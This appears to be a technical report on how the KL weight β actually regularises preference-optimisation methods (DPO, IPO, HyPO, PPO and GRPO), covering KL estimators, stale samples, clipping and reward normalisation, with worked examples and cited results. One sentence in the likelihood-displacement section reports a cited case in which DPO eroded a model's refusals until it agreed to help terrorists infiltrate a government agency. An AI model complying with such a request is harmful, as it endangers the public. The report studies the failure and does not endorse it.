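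RLHF with a separate reward model has a KL bound, while DPO has none at any β. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the exact optimum satisfies KL(π, ρ) ≤ 2R′/β. With scores between −1 and 1, the bound is 2 nats at β = 1, which rules out the 3.8-nat policy above, but 20 nats at β = 0.1, which is too loose to rule it out. The bound applies only if training reaches the optimum.

Song and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the implied reward is pointwise accurate, meaning that it is right for every prompt and every response, including those absent from the data. Supervised learning can at best guarantee accuracy on average over the data distribution.

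The formal equivalence is correct, but it does not rule out drift. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy that minimises the offline loss is the KL-regularised optimum for a reward function that best fits the comparisons. In the three-response example, many reward functions tie for the best fit, and the drifted policy is optimal for one of them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by assuming that every response has positive probability under both the sampling distribution and the reference.

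*Beyond RLHF* (2025) reaches a similar separation with a different argument. Its error bound for reverse-KL training depends on how well the data cover the class of reward models. When a method also learns the policy from fixed response pairs, the bound depends on how well those pairs cover the class of policies, which may be much harder to achieve.

### When one response always wins

β can also lose its hold on responses that are in the data. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, consider a pair in which everyone prefers w to l. The Bradley–Terry model gives a choice probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. An infinite gap divided by β is still infinite, so the optimal policy gives l zero probability for every positive β.

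People rarely all prefer the same response, but a small sample of raters often will. If 80% of people prefer w, three raters will all choose w 51% of the time, and a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

This failure doesn't always produce a large reverse KL. If w and l each start with probability 0.5 and the policy ends up always choosing w, the reverse KL is log 2, or 0.69 nats. The forward KL is infinite, because the policy never gives a response that the reference gives half the time.

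Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO (identity preference optimisation) as a remedy. DPO in effect uses the log-odds of winning as the reward, which has no upper limit. IPO uses the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Up to a constant factor, its loss for a pair is

(Δ − 1/(2β))²

A larger margin now lowers the loss only until Δ reaches 1/(2β), and beyond that raises it. With two equally likely responses and unanimous raters, the best policy chooses w with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.51 at β = 10, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. Under DPO, the optimal probability is 1 for all three values of β.

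Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked this on a toy problem with three responses and one comparison per pair, in which one response beat the other two. Over 18,000 Adam steps and ten seeds, DPO converged on the winner at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large.

But IPO does not constrain how much probability a policy gives to unseen responses. An appendix to the same paper describes a case where the reference is uniform over three responses, the data covers only two, and infinitely many policies minimise the IPO loss. In the example above, the policy that gives C 90% of the time also minimises the IPO loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same criticism, and Song and colleagues extend their infinite-KL result to IPO.

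### The same β under different losses

Tang and colleagues put DPO, IPO and an earlier method called SLiC into one family. Each applies a convex function f to βΔ:

- DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βΔ)).
- IPO uses the squared loss, (βΔ − 1)².
- SLiC uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βΔ).

What matters for regularisation is the shape of f at large margins. The logistic loss keeps falling, ever more slowly. The hinge loss becomes flat at Δ = 1/β, and the squared loss turns upwards there. Minimising each loss for a single pair at β = 0.1 gives these best margins:

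| Share preferring w | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 75% | 11 | 5 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 100% | no limit | 10 | 10 or more |

No conversion factor for β would make these columns agree, because the hinge loss has the same target margin for a slim majority as for a near-unanimous one, while the logistic margin grows more than twentyfold from the first to the second. β differs even between versions of IPO. The target margin on a unanimous pair is 1/β in Tang and colleagues' version, twice the target in Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' version.

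Near the reference, β can be roughly converted between the squared and logistic losses. Tang and colleagues expand f around Δ = 0, which gives a term that favours larger margins and a penalty on the average squared margin. Relative to the first term, the penalty has strength β for the squared loss and β/2 for the logistic loss. DPO uses the logistic loss, so it would need twice the β for the same restraint. The hinge loss has no squared term near Δ = 0.

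In the summarisation experiments, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge, quality peaked at a β of about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. That gap is much larger than the expansion implies, though the expansion holds only for small margins. The curves of quality against measured KL looked much alike for the different losses.

### Why a smaller offline penalty need not mean a smaller KL

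The squared-margin penalty is averaged over the data set. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of reverse KL also has the form of a squared penalty's gradient, with the penalty on log[π(y)/ρ(y)], but averaged over responses from the current policy. The two gradients therefore act on different responses once the policy has moved away from the data.

In the three-response example, a policy with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 has a squared margin of 0.19 and a reverse KL of 0.02 nats. Replacing it with the policy that mostly gives C cuts the squared margin to zero but raises the KL to 3.8 nats.

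Tang and colleagues built a continuous example to show that gradient descent can get stuck too. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is a copy of it shifted sideways by an adjustable amount. The penalty and the KL are both zero at zero shift, but the penalty also has local minima at large shifts, where descent could stop with the KL still high.

Their language-model results are more reassuring. Every run starts at the reference, and at large β the KL and the offline penalty rose together. At small β, the policy moved further and the relationship became much less regular. Where the relationship was regular, the penalty ranged from about 0.03 to 3 and the KL from about 0.3 to 30. Tang and colleagues describe the variation in KL as an order of magnitude more drastic. That is true in absolute terms, but both quantities grew about a hundredfold, so the comparison doesn't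 show that KL was proportionally more sensitive.

### Whether ordinary training reaches these policies

A counterexample shows that a loss permits a policy, but training may not reach it. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output the policy in Song and colleagues' proof. In the three-response example, it probably would not output the counterexample policy, because training starts at the reference, where the average gradient is zero, and only sampling noise would move the policy.

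Training on real preference data does, however, push policies away from the reference, and some of the probability goes to responses outside the pairs. In one common pattern, called likelihood displacement, the preferred response becomes less likely even as its margin over the rejected one grows. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report DPO lowering the probability of both responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this in a 410-million-parameter model, where probability moved to outputs that were already likely.

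Where the displaced probability goes can matter a great deal. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier findings that training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes". In another case, DPO moved probability away from a model's refusals until the model complied with a request to help terrorists infiltrate a government agency.

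Statistical guarantees for DPO do not rule out drift outside the data. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that when the loss is low, the policy usually shifts the ratio between two responses towards the preferred one. If the loss is within 0.005 of the best possible, the share of correct shifts is within 10 percentage points of its maximum. But they point out that both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

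Moving probability to unseen responses can also be what a developer wants. Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 shared features, with preference data on only the first 50. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. The shared features let it generalise correctly. When they gave each response its own parameter, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses even though it had no information about how good they were.

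*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) claims that DPO cannot promote desirable behaviour without sufficient coverage of high-reward responses. This is too strong, because DPO can do so if the model generalises well, but β doesn't determine whether it will.

Shared parameters can also do harm, even with full coverage. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses, rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and a uniform reference. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to favour the first, which also makes the second response, which is the best, less likely. At θ = 0.5, the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.88. Song and colleagues' proof that global coverage is sufficient does not apply here, because it assumes an accurate implied reward and this policy cannot represent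 one.

The other reason real policies stay closer to the reference than the worst case is that training is finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF benefits from reward models that fall well short of the infinite reward gaps their data imply, and that stopping DPO early can help in a similar way. In Tang and colleagues' DPO runs, a single β produced a range of KL values during training.

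### On-policy data and an explicit KL term

New comparisons of the policy's own responses would correct the drift in the three-response example. When the policy matches the reference, only about 2% of sampled pairs compare C with A or B. Once the policy gives C 90% of the time, 18% do, and people's judgments of those pairs would show whether C's new probability is justified.

However, on-policy sampling does not automatically make β a KL weight. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) proves that IPO with on-policy data has the same solution as a KL-regularised game in which two policies compete to produce the preferred response. This is generally not true of DPO. When there are two possible responses, online DPO and online IPO have the same solution only if people are evenly split between the responses.

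A more direct remedy is to add the missing KL term back to the loss. Song and colleagues' HyPO (hybrid preference optimisation) trains on the DPO loss plus λ KL(π, ρ), and estimates the KL from responses freshly sampled from the current policy, which need no preference labels. β still sets the scale of the margins, while λ sets the penalty on reverse KL, in units of DPO loss per nat.

They compared the methods on summarising Reddit posts, with β = 0.05 throughout, one pass through the data and three seeds. GPT-4 judged the summaries.

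| Model size | Method | KL(π, ρ), nats per response | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 44.9 | 42.2% |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 27.1 | 46.4% |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 69.0 | 44.4% |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 49.0 | 50.5% |

HyPO's added term cut KL by 40% in the smaller model and 29% in the larger one, with no loss of quality. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so DPO's KL of 69 nats is at least 1.3 nats per token, which is a lot of drift for a method that supposedly includes a KL penalty. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference than DPO when the larger model was trained for five passes.

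λ was only 0.0001, so at 49 nats the penalty added about 0.005 to the loss. That such a small charge removed so much KL suggests that much of DPO's drift was doing little to reduce the loss on the preference pairs.

HyPO did not keep KL within a set limit, and its win rates remained below PPO's. Training also took four to five hours, compared with one to two for DPO, because HyPO has to generate responses. In a separate chat experiment, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model scored 30.7% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 with HyPO and 28.4% with DPO, but Song and colleagues had also added a length penalty, so the KL term may not account for the whole gain.

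Chen and colleagues extend the idea to a method that tries small random changes to the model and favours those that make preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. Their online version uses unlabelled samples from the policy to adjust the step size and control reverse KL. They prove a performance guarantee for a version that enforces an exact KL limit, but the proof separately assumes that the reference covers the policies within that limit. This assumption is needed because the average KL can be small even when one rare response has become far more likely than before.

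## How the way KL is estimated changes what its weight does

PPO and GRPO usually have an explicit KL penalty, which DPO lacks. Their training code cannot compute the KL exactly, so it estimates the KL from sampled tokens. Some common estimators give the right value on average but the wrong gradient, and training uses only the gradient. The weight β then multiplies a different gradient from the one in the derivation. Depending on the estimator and where the code puts it, that gradient can be zero, vary in strength, or push the policy away from the reference.

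### Three estimators

The reverse KL of a whole response averages over every response the policy could give, which is too many to list. At a single token position, the KL can be summed exactly, but the code would have to store both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens (Zhang and Ba, 2026, *EMA Policy Gradient*). Most code therefore keeps only both models' probabilities for the sampled token.

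The standard estimators come from a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020). For a token y sampled from the policy, let δ = ρ(y)/π(y). Then:

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½(log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the log-ratio log[π(y)/ρ(y)], and the average of this log-ratio is the definition of reverse KL. k1 is therefore unbiased, meaning correct on average. It is also noisy, and it is negative whenever the sampled token was likelier under the reference. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that such an estimate can come out below zero even though KL itself never does.

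k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. Over the policy's own samples δ averages exactly 1, so the addition doesn't change the average, but it cancels some of the noise and keeps every single estimate at or above zero. k2 is never negative either, but it is biased. Its average is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) works out, and in general that is not the KL.

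Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. When the true KL was 0.5, k2's bias rose to 25%, while k3 had no bias and the lowest standard deviation of the three. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" than k2. This conclusion is about measuring KL, for example to monitor a training run. InstructGPT had used k1 in its penalty, and DeepSeek later used k3 in GRPO's loss.

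### A correct value with the wrong gradient

When training changes the policy, the average of an estimate k changes for two reasons: k takes a new value for each token, and the policy samples the tokens at new rates. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the gradient as the sum of these two effects:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π]

Here ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the model's parameters. Training code usually computes only one of the two terms. If the code adds βk to the loss, the software differentiates k while treating the sampled tokens as given, which produces E[∇k]. If the code subtracts βk from the reward, it treats k as a fixed number, and the policy-gradient algorithm produces E[k ∇log π]. Each estimator gives a different result in each place:

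- **k1.** Its derivative is ∇log π, which averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. In the loss, k1 therefore adds noise and no penalty. In the reward it gives the whole reverse-KL gradient.
- **k2.** Its derivative is log(π/ρ) ∇log π, which is exactly what k1 gives in the reward. So k2 has the wrong value but the right gradient when it is in the loss.
- **k3.** Its derivative is (1 − δ) ∇log π, which averages to the gradient of the forward KL. In the reward, k3 gives the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient.

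A two-token vocabulary makes the differences concrete. Suppose the policy gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. The policy has one parameter, the logit θ = log[π(A)/π(B)]. Raising θ changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.2 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.8. The log-ratios are 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B, so the true gradient is

0.8 × 0.470 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.916) × (−0.8) = 0.222

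Training moves against the gradient of a penalty, so a positive number lowers θ and brings the policy back towards the reference. The same calculation for each estimator gives:

| Estimator | Average value (true KL: 0.193) | Gradient in the reward | Gradient in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 |
| k3 | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 |

Putting k3 in the reward gives a gradient with the wrong sign. k3 is 0.095 for A and 0.584 for B, so subtracting it from the reward penalizes B more than A, although the policy already produces B too rarely. k1 avoids this problem because it is negative for B and so gives it a bonus. Putting k3 in both the reward and the loss also works, since the two gradients, −0.078 and 0.300, add up to the correct value of 0.222.

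Tang and Munos argue that the penalty from k3 in the loss is an accident. Multiplying the added term δ − 1 by any number c doesn't change the average estimate, but it makes the expected gradient of the loss c times the forward-KL gradient. The factor c therefore acts as a second KL weight, with no penalty at c = 0 and a penalty twice as strong at c = 2.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, recommend using either k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss, and prove that the two have the same expected gradient when responses are sampled from the current policy. They say this equivalence was previously unrecognised, though Tang and Munos had already derived the correct gradient for k2 in the loss.

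### One β, a varying force

Near the reference, k3 in the loss approximates the true penalty well, because forward and reverse KL have almost the same gradient there. Further away, the two gradients differ. If the two-token policy moves to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the true gradient is 0.045 and the k3 gradient is 0.49, about eleven times as large. About 99% of the k3 gradient comes from token B, which the policy samples 1% of the time. A batch of 100 such tokens has a 37% chance of containing no B, and the penalty's gradient would then be tiny.

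The k3 gradient can also be too weak. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 0.001 and the policy has raised it to 0.1. The true gradient is 0.42 and the k3 gradient is 0.10, less than a quarter as strong. Liu and colleagues explain both errors by comparing the factors that multiply ∇log π, which are −log δ for the true gradient and 1 − δ for k3, where δ is the reference's probability for a token divided by the policy's. When the policy has made a token far more likely than the reference did, δ is close to zero. As δ shrinks, −log δ grows without limit, while 1 − δ stays below 1. When the policy has made a token far less likely, δ is large, and 1 − δ grows much faster in size than the logarithm.

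With k3 in the loss, the penalty pushes back strongly when the policy stops giving responses that the reference model gives, but only weakly when it starts giving responses that the reference model almost never gives. The penalty is therefore weak against an odd response that turns up in training and that the reward model scores too highly.

This changes where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Tang and Munos give the optimum for a forward-KL penalty:

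π(y) = βρ(y)/[λ − r(y)]

where λ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. (They call this direction "reverse KL".) Take the earlier prompt with two responses, where the reference gives the good one a probability of 0.1 and the rewards are 1 and 0, and treat each response as a single token. The last column gives the effective KL weight of the forward-KL policy:

| Written β | Good response, reverse KL | Good response, forward KL | Effective KL weight |
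| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 0.01 | 1.0000 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Cutting the written β a hundredfold cuts the effective weight only about fivefold, because a forward-KL penalty grows very large as the trained model's probability for any of the reference model's usual responses approaches zero.

Tang and Munos confirmed the different end point in simulations with 100 possible responses. With the correct gradient, the policy came close to the tilted optimum, and closer with more samples per step. With k3 in the loss, it approached the forward-KL optimum instead. For real responses of many tokens, the formula for that optimum is only a rough guide. The k3 loss adds up a forward KL at each token but averages over partial responses written by the policy, whereas a true forward KL between whole responses would average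 over partial responses from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the loss does not follow the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

k3 is even less suitable when the code applies it to a whole response at once. If a sampled response is 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) deals with language models that do not write strictly from left to right and so need a score for the response as a whole. It rejects k3 because of this exponential and uses k2, which trained stably on Sudoku puzzles.

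### What happens in training

In the most systematic comparison, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH data set of competition problems, rewarding correct final answers. They put k1 or k3 in either the reward or the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. All responses in these runs were on-policy, so staleness could not explain the differences in results.

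With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at some values of β for Qwen and at every value except 0.1 for Llama. The KL term's gradient is zero on average but still noisy, and Shah and colleagues suggest that this noise caused the instability. As expected from the zero average, the stable Qwen runs performed much like runs with no KL penalty, though someone who saw a β of 0.05 in the configuration would have assumed there was one.

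With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β tested. People usually raise β when a model drifts too far from the reference model, but here that could have made the drift worse, because β scales a term that can push the model away from the reference.

The other two configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, both trained stably, and each scored higher with lower values of β. Shah and colleagues then tested the trained models on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, with three seeds. For Qwen at β = 0.05, k1 in the reward had higher accuracy than k3 in the loss, with an average relative improvement of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the relative improvement was larger on mathematics (15.94%) than on science (3.65%), so the results don't support a general rule that a correct KL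 gradient mainly helps on unfamiliar subjects.

At β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also put k3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient. Qwen then did about as well as with k1 in the reward, and better than with k3 in the loss alone. This makes it less likely that the advantage of k1 in the reward came from k1 itself.

It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from having the right gradient. Shah and colleagues compared the configurations at equal β, but the same β restrains the model by different amounts in each. Lower β helped in every configuration, so k1 in the reward may have done better partly because it restrained the model less. The configurations also differ in that a KL term in the reward penalizes each token for the KL of the tokens that follow it, while a KL term in the loss does not.

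Tang and Munos compared a correct gradient with k3 in the loss at equal achieved KL. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH with β = 0.001, the two methods reached about the same reward for the same KL. They attribute this to the policy staying close to the reference, where the two directions of KL hardly differ. To test what happens when the models start far apart, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them. The correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress.

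Shah and colleagues' measurements of drift also fit the derivation. During Qwen's training, forward KL stayed lower and the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, stayed higher with k3 in the loss than with k1 in the reward. But Shah and colleagues say neither measurement directly explains why k1 in the reward scored better.

When Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run without a KL term did best. Their results therefore do not show that a correct KL penalty is better than none.

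### Stale samples

All of the gradients so far assume that the current policy produced the responses. In practice, developers often generate a large batch of responses, split it up and take several optimisation steps on it. After the first step, the remaining responses come from an earlier version of the policy. Large training systems also generate new responses while training continues, so the policy has changed even more by the time those responses are used. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on one of DeepSeek's large language models, notes that a mismatch can also arise because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

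In the two-token example, if the old policy (0.8, 0.2) produced the samples, the current policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the reference is still (0.5, 0.5), then the true reverse-KL gradient is 0.20 and the forward-KL gradient is 0.40. Without a correction, k3 in the loss gives 0.76 and k2 in the loss gives 0.34. k1 in the loss no longer averages to zero but gives −0.10, which pushes the policy further from the old policy and, in this example, also further from the reference. This may be one reason Shah and colleagues saw worse instability with k1 in the loss when they reused each batch for several steps.

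The remedy is to multiply each token's term by an importance weight, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term. Liu and colleagues found the same omission in other methods that put KL in the loss. A KL penalty in PPO's reward gets the weight automatically, because PPO weights everything in the reward.

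*DeepSeek-V3.2* added the importance weight to its version of GRPO. It reports that the plain k3 gradient puts unbounded weight on tokens that have become much rarer under the policy than under the reference, and that the resulting noise made training unstable. The importance weight corrects for stale samples, but it also changes the penalty from forward to reverse KL. It contains the current policy's probability, so differentiating it supplies the missing half of the gradient. In the example, k3 gives the correct 0.20 when the importance weight is differentiated and 0.40 when it is held fixed. Zhang and Ba separate these two effects and point out that the change to reverse KL also happens on fresh samples. A developer who adds the importance weight and keeps β the same therefore changes the penalty, in this example from 0.76 to 0.20.

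Logged KL values can be wrong in the same way. PyTorch's documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate* warns that when the tokens were not sampled from the model k3 assumes, the average of k3 still measures a difference between the two models but no longer estimates the KL in either direction.

An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the weights of all its tokens together, which is too noisy for long responses. Shah and colleagues accept that none of their four configurations has an unbiased gradient on stale data, but they still tested them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with β = 0.005 and three levels of staleness. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, with k1 in the loss, or with k3 in the reward. It was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, and k1 in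 the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test. A KL penalty can evidently help stabilize training even when β no longer has its exact meaning.

### Clipped log-ratios

Some code also sets any log-ratio above a threshold τ to τ, and any below −τ to −τ, so that a few extreme responses don't dominate a batch. (This is separate from the clip range in PPO and GRPO.) *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) analyses the trade-off. A smaller τ reduces sampling noise but introduces an error of up to β times the average amount cut off. More samples reduce the noise but not this error, because the code is now estimating a different objective.

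They derive a rule for choosing τ that clips a smaller fraction of responses as the sample grows. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, the rule clips about 14% of responses for 1,000 prompts and about 4% for 10,000. It minimises an upper bound on the error in estimating the objective for a given policy, so the τ it gives may not be the one that trains the best model.

Clipping changes what β means mainly by capping the penalty on each response. Once a response's log-ratio passes τ, making the response more likely no longer increases its penalty, so the penalty stops growing where the policy has moved furthest from the reference. Suppose β = 0.1 and τ = 5, and the reward model gives 1 to a strange response that the reference produces one time in a million, and 0 to everything else. Under the exact objective, the best policy gives the strange response about 2% of the time. With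 clipping, the penalty on that response can never exceed 0.5, which is less than the reward of 1, so the best policy gives it at least 99% of the time.

### The case for k3 in the loss

Tang and Munos call k3 in the loss a bug. Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of KL as a design choice, and prove that k3's average equals an unnormalised KL, a version of the divergence that also works for quantities that don't sum to 1. There is a reasonable case for using k3 in the loss. On fresh samples it is a real penalty, it is zero only when the policy matches the reference at every token the policy can reach, and it trained stably in every main experiment by Shah and colleagues. A developer who wants the model to keep all of its old behaviours may even prefer forward KL. But the tilted optimum no longer applies, and β can't be read as the penalty per nat of reverse KL.

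The strongest evidence for forward KL comes from Zhang and Ba. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine, and replaced the fixed reference with a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights. They also computed most of the KL exactly, by summing over the most likely tokens at each position and sampling only from the rest. Average accuracy over seven data sets was 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. Forward KL kept the policy more random for most of training. Reverse KL reached 42.5% once they added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others, so the benefit may come from preserving randomness rather than from the direction of KL itself.

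Zhang and Ba also dispute the advice to put KL in the reward. They argue that penalizing each token for the KL of everything that follows is unhelpful when answers are long and the reward is reliable. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty in the reward and a similar moving reference, reached 10.6% on these tasks, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. This conflicts with the results of Shah and colleagues, but it compares two complete methods, so it can't isolate the effect of where the KL term is placed.

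Their comparison with ordinary k3 is cleaner because both runs used the moving reference, and k3 in the loss has the same average gradient on fresh samples as the nearly exact forward KL. Yet k3 reached only 34.8%, against 42.3% for the nearly exact version. Even when the direction of KL is the same, noise in its estimate can change how a penalty affects the trained model, and β does not reflect that noise.

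## How reward scaling changes the effective KL weight

Even with an exact KL gradient, β is meaningful only relative to the reward scale, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Likewise, scaling up one prompt's rewards lowers the effective KL weight on that prompt. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use this deliberately in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* to raise pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. They prove that ordinary training has the same optimum as training on pass@k with KL weight β if each prompt's KL weight is set to β/[k(1 − p*)^(k−1)], where p* is the success rate at that optimum. With k = 4, the weight is 0.34β for a prompt with p* = 0.1 and 250β for one with p* = 0.9. GRPO also gives each prompt a different KL weight, but as a side effect of how it rescales rewards, and its weights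 shift during training.

### What dividing by the standard deviation does

GRPO normalises each reward by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the policy's success rate on the prompt is p. In a very large group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the normalised reward is √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one (Mroueh, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*).

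The gap between a correct and a wrong answer was 1 before the division and is 1/√(p(1 − p)) after it. GRPO's KL penalty is a separate term in the loss, so the division leaves it alone. The balance between the two is therefore the same as with the original rewards and a KL weight of

β√(p(1 − p))

The effective KL weight is 0.5β for a prompt with success rate p = 0.5, 0.3β at p = 0.9 and about 0.1β at p = 0.99. If training raises a prompt's success rate from 50% to 99%, its effective KL weight falls fivefold, although the configured β stays the same.

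The division also changes the objective. Subtracting the mean has no effect on the average gradient, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. Without the division, the average reward gradient is therefore ∇p. With it, the gradient is ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of arcsin u is 1/√(1 − u²), so setting u = √p gives

d/dp [2 arcsin √p] = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

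In the limit of large groups, GRPO therefore increases 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. Improving a prompt from 50% to 60% adds 0.20 to this objective, while improving one from 89% to 99% adds 0.48. The gains are symmetric around 50%, so going from 1% to 11% also adds 0.48. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues) derives this objective and credits an earlier paper with noticing it.

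Real groups are often small, which weakens the effect a good deal. At p = 0.99, about 92% of groups of eight contain only correct answers. All the rewards in such a group are equal, so subtracting the mean leaves zeros and the group adds nothing to the reward gradient. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) derives the exact factor that multiplies ∇p for a group of size G, and proves that it always lies between 2(G − 1)/G and √(G − 1). Dividing β by this factor gives the effective KL weight:

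| Group size | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00β | 1.00β | 1.00β |
| 8 | 0.54β | 0.43β | 0.38β |
| 64 | 0.50β | 0.31β | 0.15β |
| Very large | 0.50β | 0.30β | 0.10β |

The effective KL weight varies by less than a third over this range with groups of eight, and doesn't vary at all with groups of two. The formula β√(p(1 − p)) approximates the weight well for groups of 64 but gives too much variation for groups of eight. Changing the group size also changes the effective KL weight.

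Normalisation makes the units of reward irrelevant, so multiplying every reward by ten has no effect. But it also discards the size of the differences between rewards. In a group of two, scores of 0.50 and 0.51 become −1 and +1, just as scores of 0 and 1 would, so a trivial difference in reward carries as much weight relative to the KL penalty as a large one.

Fixing the reward scale before GRPO doesn't prevent this. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rescale each of several rewards for medical answers with frozen statistics before combining them. This helps control how much each reward counts relative to the others, but GRPO then divides out the overall scale of the total.

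### Where GRPO settles

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, work out GRPO's stationary policies, meaning those that GRPO would leave unchanged if they generated the next batch. These are not the tilted optimum. Ignoring clipping and treating each response as a single unit, they find that every response a stationary policy can give satisfies

π(y) = ρ(y) / {1 − [A(y) − Ā]/β}

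Here A(y) is the average normalised reward of y when the policy supplies the rest of the group, and Ā is the average of A over the policy's responses. This formula has a fraction where the tilted optimum has an exponential, because the k3 penalty in GRPO's loss has the gradient of forward KL. Vojnovic and Yun call KL(ρ, π) "reverse KL" and KL(π, ρ) "direct" KL, but in this report KL(ρ, π) is forward KL.

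The formula has a closed solution for a question with two possible answers. Let ρ be the reference's probability for the better answer and p the trained policy's. With groups of two and rewards that don't vary at random,

p = ½{1 − β + √[(1 − β)² + 4βρ]}

If the rewards are noisy, β/γ takes the place of β, where γ is the probability that the better answer scores higher minus the probability that it scores lower. With very large groups,

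p = {1 + 2β²ρ + √[1 + 4β²ρ(1 − ρ)]} / [2(1 + β²)]

For the familiar example with ρ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, the probabilities of the good answer are:

| β | Tilted optimum | GRPO, groups of two | GRPO, very large groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.91 | 0.992 |
| 0.04 | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.9987 |

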